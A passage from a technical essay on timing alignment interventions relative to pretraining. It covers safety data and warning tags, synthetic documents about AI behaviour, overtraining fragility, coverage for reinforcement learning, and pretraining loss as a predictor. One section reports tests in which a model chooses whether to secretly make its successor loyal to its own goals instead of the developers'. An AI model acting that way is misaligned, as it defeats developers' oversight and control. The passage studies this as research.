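The researchers then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. At that point, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared after a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with after mathematics training |
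|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus texts about ethics | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the results worse, probably because the model then had little basis for recognising a harmful request. The gains came from adding examples of how to handle harmful material.

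The full method, which also inserts a warning tag at random points in harmful pages, lowered the compliance rate to about 8%. When the finished model writes, the generation program considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. A model with standard pretraining, with the tags added only in fine-tuning, complied with about 30% of requests. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has to be built in early.

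That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the model with late tags also appears to have lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics texts. Compared with the matching rows of the table, late tags reduced the rate from 39% to 30%, and early tags reduced it from 20% to 8%. Early tags still look better, especially when the reduction is measured as a share of the starting rate, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline figures.

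### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly with the same data and model size. They began the interventions at the start of pretraining, 20% or 60% of the way through, or not at all. Until the interventions began, the model trained only on safe text.

The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model was later trained and sampled. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and least safe without them. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But when the generation program used the warning tags, the models that had seen the tags from the beginning were safest. This may be because the tags are more useful when the model predicts them accurately, which should improve with more training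 on them. These models' internal signals also separated safe text from harmful text most cleanly.

Early interventions showed no sign of harming general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2% when interventions started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. Models with earlier interventions were also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

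Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning basic language and facts before it learns about safety. They acknowledge that models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, although more data didn't consistently make models safer. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, far more than a short conversion would use, so the experiment can't show whether the last 1% of pretraining would have been enough.

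### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), does include a much shorter late stage. It starts from the premise that web text contains many stories and arguments about dangerous AI, and that a model may draw on them when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly argues that preference training may leave in place any behaviour consistent with how the pretraining text portrays AI.

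Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added artificial documents, such as news reports, stories and textbook chapters, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the training data. For other models, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly, or removed most text about AI from the data.

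The researchers tested the models with thousands of two-choice questions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The questions were split into two sets, and the researchers wrote artificial documents about the situations in only one of them. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

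| Pretraining data | Questions covered by documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The large improvement on the other questions shows that the models hadn't merely memorised answers to particular situations. But choosing between two answers is far easier than behaving well through a long task, and models of this size aren't capable enough to test for more sophisticated misbehaviour.

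The difference also survived later training. The researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning on conversations and the same DPO, then told each to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples in its pretraining chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The later safety data mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception by the AI, so the result doesn't fairly compare early and late training. Later training aimed at the same behaviour might have closed much of the gap. Oddly, the model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one.

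The more informative test varied when the model was trained on the good examples. One version trained on them throughout, while the other got them only after the base model was finished, in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the number already used. Half of the tokens in that stage were artificial. After the same later training, the first version chose the bad option 13.2% of the time and the late version 15.2%. The late version had trained on only about a tenth as many artificial documents, and its average on seven general tests fell by two points, compared with four for the first.

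Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, found that a late stage of 10% was clearly worse. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can probably learn from relatively few examples which of two described actions an AI assistant would choose, while avoiding personal information requires many small changes to what it writes. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a gap of two points could also be partly due to chance.

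### Changes of loss and changes of data

Only some of these experiments involve a new objective, although they are often presented as evidence about whether to align a model early or late.

| Project | Loss | Data | Early compared with late | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Log loss → learned reward with KL penalty | Demonstrations and user prompts | Late only, about 1.6% extra compute | Reading and translation skill, mostly recovered |
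| Good and bad markers | Unchanged | Every sentence marked | Early better for toxicity and personal information | Some variety and coding skill |
| Rewritten and tagged web text | Unchanged | Rewritten pages, refusals, ethics texts, tags | Early tags better, but other data differed | No clear loss on standard tests |
| The same data with different starts | Unchanged | As above | Best start depends on how the model generates text | No clear loss |
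| Documents about AI | Unchanged | About 1% artificial documents | Nearly equal after later training | Two to four points on general tests |

In all but the first row, the model learns to predict the next token throughout training. Sam and colleagues state that their tags are ordinary text and that the training loss is unchanged. Changing the data can still serve much the same purpose as changing the loss, since markers or tags identify the text people approve of. For small models, it even seems to work better, judging by how poorly the reward-weighted losses did in pretraining.

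None of these projects trained one model on human rankings throughout pretraining and another on the same rankings afterwards. This comparison would be difficult because people can't usefully rank the output of an untrained model, and rankings collected later apply to text from a model that has already learned to write. The reward model could score existing web text instead, which is close to what the automatic scorers did in the marker experiment.

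### Why developers may still prefer a late change

Even if building preferences into pretraining makes them more durable, a developer may not want that. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. They also followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of these contractors and researchers rather than human values in general, and that no single model can satisfy everyone.

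They suggest making separate versions for groups with different values. With a late conversion, this takes little extra compute. At InstructGPT's prices, one base model and ten conversions would take

3,640 + 10 × 60 = 4,240 petaflop/s-days,

or 1.16 times the compute of pretraining alone. Building ten sets of values into ten models from the start would take 36,400.

Changing the objective after pretraining also makes mistakes easier to correct. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. They could correct the instructions, collect new rankings and repeat the last stages of training without redoing the pretraining. They could also change the priority given to helpfulness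 over avoiding harm, which they had already reversed when evaluating the finished models.

If a flawed scorer had labelled the entire pretraining dataset, correcting the error would mean retraining the model or trying to override what it had learned. The evidence of drift is therefore also an argument against early intervention, since a mistaken value learned in pretraining should be as hard to remove as a harmful habit. Markers partly avoid this problem because the user can choose which one to start with, but only for qualities that were scored beforehand.

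The short final stage that Tice and colleagues tested is a compromise. Each of their full pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs. If time grows in proportion to tokens, a stage of 1 billion tokens would take about 40 hours. A developer could revise the documents and repeat the stage many times, then continue with ordinary preference training.

### Combining the stages

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences, it added to the pretraining objective rather than fully replacing it. It first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations mixed with 10% pretraining text, because this helped the next stage. It then trained the model on the learned reward and next-token prediction at the same time.

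More recent recipes use more data and often replace the reward model with DPO. Tice and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 recipe. They fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then used DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers, including 26,000 about safety. They say leading laboratories also commonly use other methods, including constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

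Their own models went through none of these, so it is unclear how much of the benefit from a few hundred million tokens of good examples would remain after a long period of reinforcement learning. In one harder test, they trained a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, and good examples in pretraining didn't prevent it from starting to misbehave more generally.

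## Whether the best pretrained model is the best one to convert

A developer with several pretrained models will normally convert the one with the lowest pretraining loss, which is usually a good choice. In a large set of controlled experiments with chess models, pretraining loss predicted the results of reinforcement learning well. But one language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after instruction tuning than its own checkpoint from 2.3 trillion. Some models also fine-tune better if pretraining ends before the learning rate falls, even though this leaves them with a higher pretraining loss.

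### When the order of checkpoints changes

Running scaling experiments once on a simple loss, then branching to other objectives, saves compute only if the pretraining loss ranks models in the same order as they would rank after conversion. The scores can change as long as the order doesn't. For example, conversion could lower the scores of a developer's three checkpoints on a general test without changing which one is best.

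| Checkpoint | Pretraining loss | Score before conversion | After losing 3 points each | After losing 2, 3 and 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.60 | 60 | 57 | 58 |
| B | 2.50 | 64 | 61 | 61 |
| C | 2.45 | 66 | 63 | 59 |

If every checkpoint loses three points in conversion, C is still the best model afterward. If better checkpoints lose more, B can end up ahead of C, in which case the extra training from B to C made the final model worse. Measuring the pretraining loss more precisely wouldn't help predict this, because C does have the lowest pretraining loss.

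### Longer pretraining, worse results

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this kind of reversal in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on a set of conversations, choosing for each the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following score.

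The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but the models fine-tuned from its checkpoints didn't. The one fine-tuned from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

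The effect depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores. But it also made the models lose more of their earlier abilities, and the checkpoint with the longest pretraining ended up scoring lower than earlier ones on a test of everyday physical knowledge.

No reversal appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only mildly reassuring for larger models, because that model was trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, while the reversal in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500. Nobody has shown that this ratio determines when the reversal starts, but if it does, the 7-billion-parameter model was far below the threshold.

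The OLMo-1B comparison also mixes the effect of more training tokens with that of a lower learning rate, because all the checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

They first added random noise to the pretrained weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so longer pretraining still helped. Later the extra damage outweighed the improvement.

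Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually raised the 30-million-parameter model's loss on its original web text for four of six tasks. For two of the six, performance on the new task also got worse. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but it sometimes made the model learn less of the new task.

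*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder effect. Among checkpoints fine-tuned on the same conversations, loss on a different set of chats stopped improving or rose slightly with longer pretraining. But chat models made from late checkpoints won about half their comparisons with one made from the final checkpoint, so the extra pretraining made no noticeable difference to chat quality.

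### Why a better model can be easier to damage

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also gives noise in the weights another way to affect the output. With noise of variance γ² in a network of width d, the overall change in loss is

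(2dγ² − σ)σ.

If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the noisy model's loss by 6, and learning the next feature, of strength 2, lowers it by 2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25, although it would have lowered the loss without noise. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task, but a real language model is far more complicated than this network.

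The same idea applies to any model if the change in its weights is small. Near the end of pretraining, the loss is roughly at the bottom of a valley, and moving the weights raises it by about

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature,

where curvature measures how steeply the valley rises in that direction. Suppose model B has a loss of 2.50 and a curvature of 2, and model C has a loss of 2.45 and a curvature of 6. If fine-tuning moves both by a squared distance of 0.05, B's loss on the pretraining data rises to 2.55 and C's to 2.60. If it moves them half as far, the losses are 2.51 and 2.49, and C is ahead again. The best model to convert can therefore depend on how large a change the conversion requires.

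Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens, makes models sensitive. In a one-dimensional valley with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, a training step with learning rate η changes the weight from w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weight farther from it than before. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of steep valleys, and halving the rate allows valleys twice as steep. This rule comes from simpler kinds of training, and nobody has proved that it holds for language models.

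Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different times in the same way. Forgetting and sensitivity to noise both jumped just when the learning rate began to fall. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, noise sensitivity also stayed flat until the rate fell. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

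It also doesn't fully explain the earlier experiments, where longer runs were still more sensitive even though every small model finished at a learning rate of zero. But under a cosine schedule, a longer run also takes more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments can't completely separate the two explanations. A clean test would vary the number of training tokens at a constant learning rate, then give every checkpoint a cooldown with the same number of steps.

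### Fine-tuning before the learning rate has fallen

If the cooldown makes a model fragile, skipping it might be better. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1- and 8-billion-parameter models in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared a constant learning rate with several schedules that lowered it, then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning rate for each. The table shows how the constant-rate model differed from the best of the others on each measure. Some models also had a second stage of pretraining on selected data, with the rate still constant.

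| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, second stage | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, second stage | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, second stage | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the constant-rate model had a higher loss and a lower score before fine-tuning, but a slightly higher score afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model with a second stage, lowering the rate only in that stage gave the best results before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning this version scored 2.5 points below the constant-rate one.

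Yano and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate made the curvature two to three times as high, and that models with higher curvature tended to do worse after fine-tuning. Part of the constant-rate model's gain may have a simpler explanation. If the learning rate falls during fine-tuning, the model gets its cooldown then, so its poor score before fine-tuning partly reflects unfinished training.

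A short cooldown may be a reasonable compromise. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens with cooldowns of different lengths in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. A cooldown over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss. But after fine-tuning on code, the shortest cooldown they tried, 5%, gave the best combination of learning the new data and retaining earlier knowledge.

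They also tried to lower the curvature directly with a method called SAM. At each step, the training program briefly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute for each step, so for a larger test they took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM only for the last 50 billion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model had lost 31% less of its general ability than one trained with the standard final stage.

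All these fine-tuning experiments changed the data and kept log loss, so they are only indirect evidence about changing the objective. The explanation based on curvature should apply to either change, since it depends on how far the weights move and not on why they move. If so, it favours introducing a new objective during the cooldown, as Subramanian and colleagues did with their weather models, rather than after it. A developer can still cool down one copy of a checkpoint on the old loss for the scaling curve and convert another copy that hasn't had a cooldown.

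### Enough probability on good answers

Reinforcement learning has a further requirement, because the base model must sometimes produce a good answer for the reward to reinforce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity called coverage. Take a prompt x and an answer y from the training data. If the data give this answer probability π(y|x) and the model gives it p(y|x), then

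Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N.

This is the share of answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. Despite the name, a lower value is better. N corresponds roughly to the number of attempts the model gets.

Suppose every problem has exactly one correct answer, and the data always give it. The ratio is then 1 divided by the model's probability of answering correctly. An "even" model is equally likely to solve every problem, while an "uneven" one is good at half of them and almost never solves the rest.

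| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.01 on every problem | 0.5 on half, 0.0002 on half |
| Average log loss per answer | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Cov₅₀₀ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Solved in one attempt | 1% | 25% |
| Solved within 500 attempts | 99% | 55% |

The two models have the same loss, and the uneven one scores far higher on a test with one attempt per problem. But if a training program samples 500 answers to each problem, the even model will produce at least one correct answer to reward on 99% of problems, compared with 55% for the uneven model. The even model is therefore the better candidate for reinforcement learning with many samples, although the uneven one is better for immediate use.

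A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N of at least e (about 2.7),

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1),

where D is how far the model's average log loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible. In the example, D is 4.61 and the limit is 0.88 for both models, which is true but doesn't distinguish between them. For long answers it can be useless. An excess of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and for N = 500 the limit is then 1.9, although no probability can exceed 1.

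Their more encouraging main result is that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage sooner than it produces a low loss on whole answers. For example, an answer that occurs once in 10,000 cases will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000. If it is, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it zero probability, so the model's expected log loss is infinite. Yet the model leaves only 0.01% of cases uncovered. This helps explain why reinforcement learning works at all after pretraining on a loss that ignores the reward.

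Chen and colleagues also trained small models on a graph reasoning task. The models' loss kept improving, but their coverage sometimes got worse, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't the best when the models had many attempts. Coverage predicted success better than loss did when N, the number of attempts, was large, and about as well when N was small.

The theory applies most directly to choosing the best of N answers, and its connection to reinforcement learning is less certain. It also assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task. Developers can't calculate coverage exactly because they don't know the true probabilities in the data, so Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints through a kind of tournament. For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k on the base model is a practical substitute. It can detect differences that an average can hide, as average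 loss hid the large differences between infilling models.

### How well pretraining loss predicts later results

The best evidence in favour of pretraining loss comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they used chess because a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on examples of lines of play to consider, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The model got a reward of 1 for playing the whole solution and 0 otherwise.

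Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This share rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and it rose faster in models with longer pretraining.

Before reinforcement learning, the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget was also close to the best size for solving puzzles, whether the model had one attempt or 16. The decoupling argument depends on this kind of agreement, but Shen and colleagues showed it for the pretrained models and not for a full set of converted ones.

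For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. For larger models, reinforcement learning hardly improved the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and additional pretraining often helped more. A developer who wants one reliable answer might therefore stop pretraining earlier than a developer who can check many answers.

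Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. With longer pretraining, the model improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it. This doesn't conflict with the OLMo-1B result, because 200 billion tokens is only 200 per parameter, far below the level at which longer pretraining made OLMo-1B's results worse.

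Pretraining loss can be a less reliable guide to performance after fine-tuning when models differ in their training settings as well as in the amount of training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Models with lower pretraining loss were generally better at reasoning after fine-tuning, but there were exceptions. A 1-billion-parameter model had its lowest loss, 2.609, with a weight decay of 0.1. The loss rose to 2.621 with a weight decay of 0.3 and to 2.706 with 1.0, yet both of these versions were noticeably better after fine-tuning.

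### OpenAI's loss record

Developers still rely on pretraining loss even though later training matters so much. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed using it to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He uses log-perplexity, another name for average log loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

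Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement remains after conversion.

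Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

o3 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning and GPT-4.5 didn't, so the apparent reversal between them doesn't show that o3's base model was the better one to convert. To find out which was the better starting point, OpenAI would have to give both base models the same later training. GPT-4.5 did score higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss and also lacked the extensive reasoning training.

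In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much open-weight reasoning models improve in ways that base-model loss doesn't capture. Among models with the same base-model loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a developer could predict a good part of a model's final ability from its base loss, but would also need to know how recent its post-training was.

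### Testing the order before choosing a scale

A developer can check whether the order holds by converting several small checkpoints before choosing the size and length of the large run. The test should include models with as many tokens per parameter as the large one will have, because very long pretraining is where reversals have appeared. Suppose the plan is for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. A 100-million-parameter model reaches the same ratio with 187.5 billion tokens and needs only 1/6,400 of the compute. Ten such runs, with a conversion that adds 10% to each, would take

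10 × 1.1 / 6,400 ≈ 0.17%

of the compute for the large run.

The developer should tune the conversion learning rate separately for each checkpoint, since a rate that suits a lightly trained model may damage a heavily trained one. The developer should also test the old skills as well as the new task, and convert copies from both before and after the cooldown. Another test, adding the same random noise to every checkpoint, takes even less compute because it requires no training. If the loss rises much more in the longer-trained models, they may lose their lead after a large change. Before reinforcement learning, it also helps to count the problems the base model never solves in, say, 256 attempts.

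Developers may not have to finish every conversion. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of fine-tuning from a short standard trial and a description of the dataset. Across more than 1,300 runs, this worked better than extrapolating from the early part of each run. But all the runs started from the same Qwen model, so the method would need further testing before being used to choose between base models.

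Small tests can still miss a change in the models' ranking that appears only at larger scale, as with the short and long rollouts in the robotics experiments of Zholus and colleagues. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison at several sizes and check whether the gaps between converted models shrink as size increases. If the gaps shrink, or if the ranking already differs from the ranking by pretraining loss, fitting the scaling curve to the converted models is safer.
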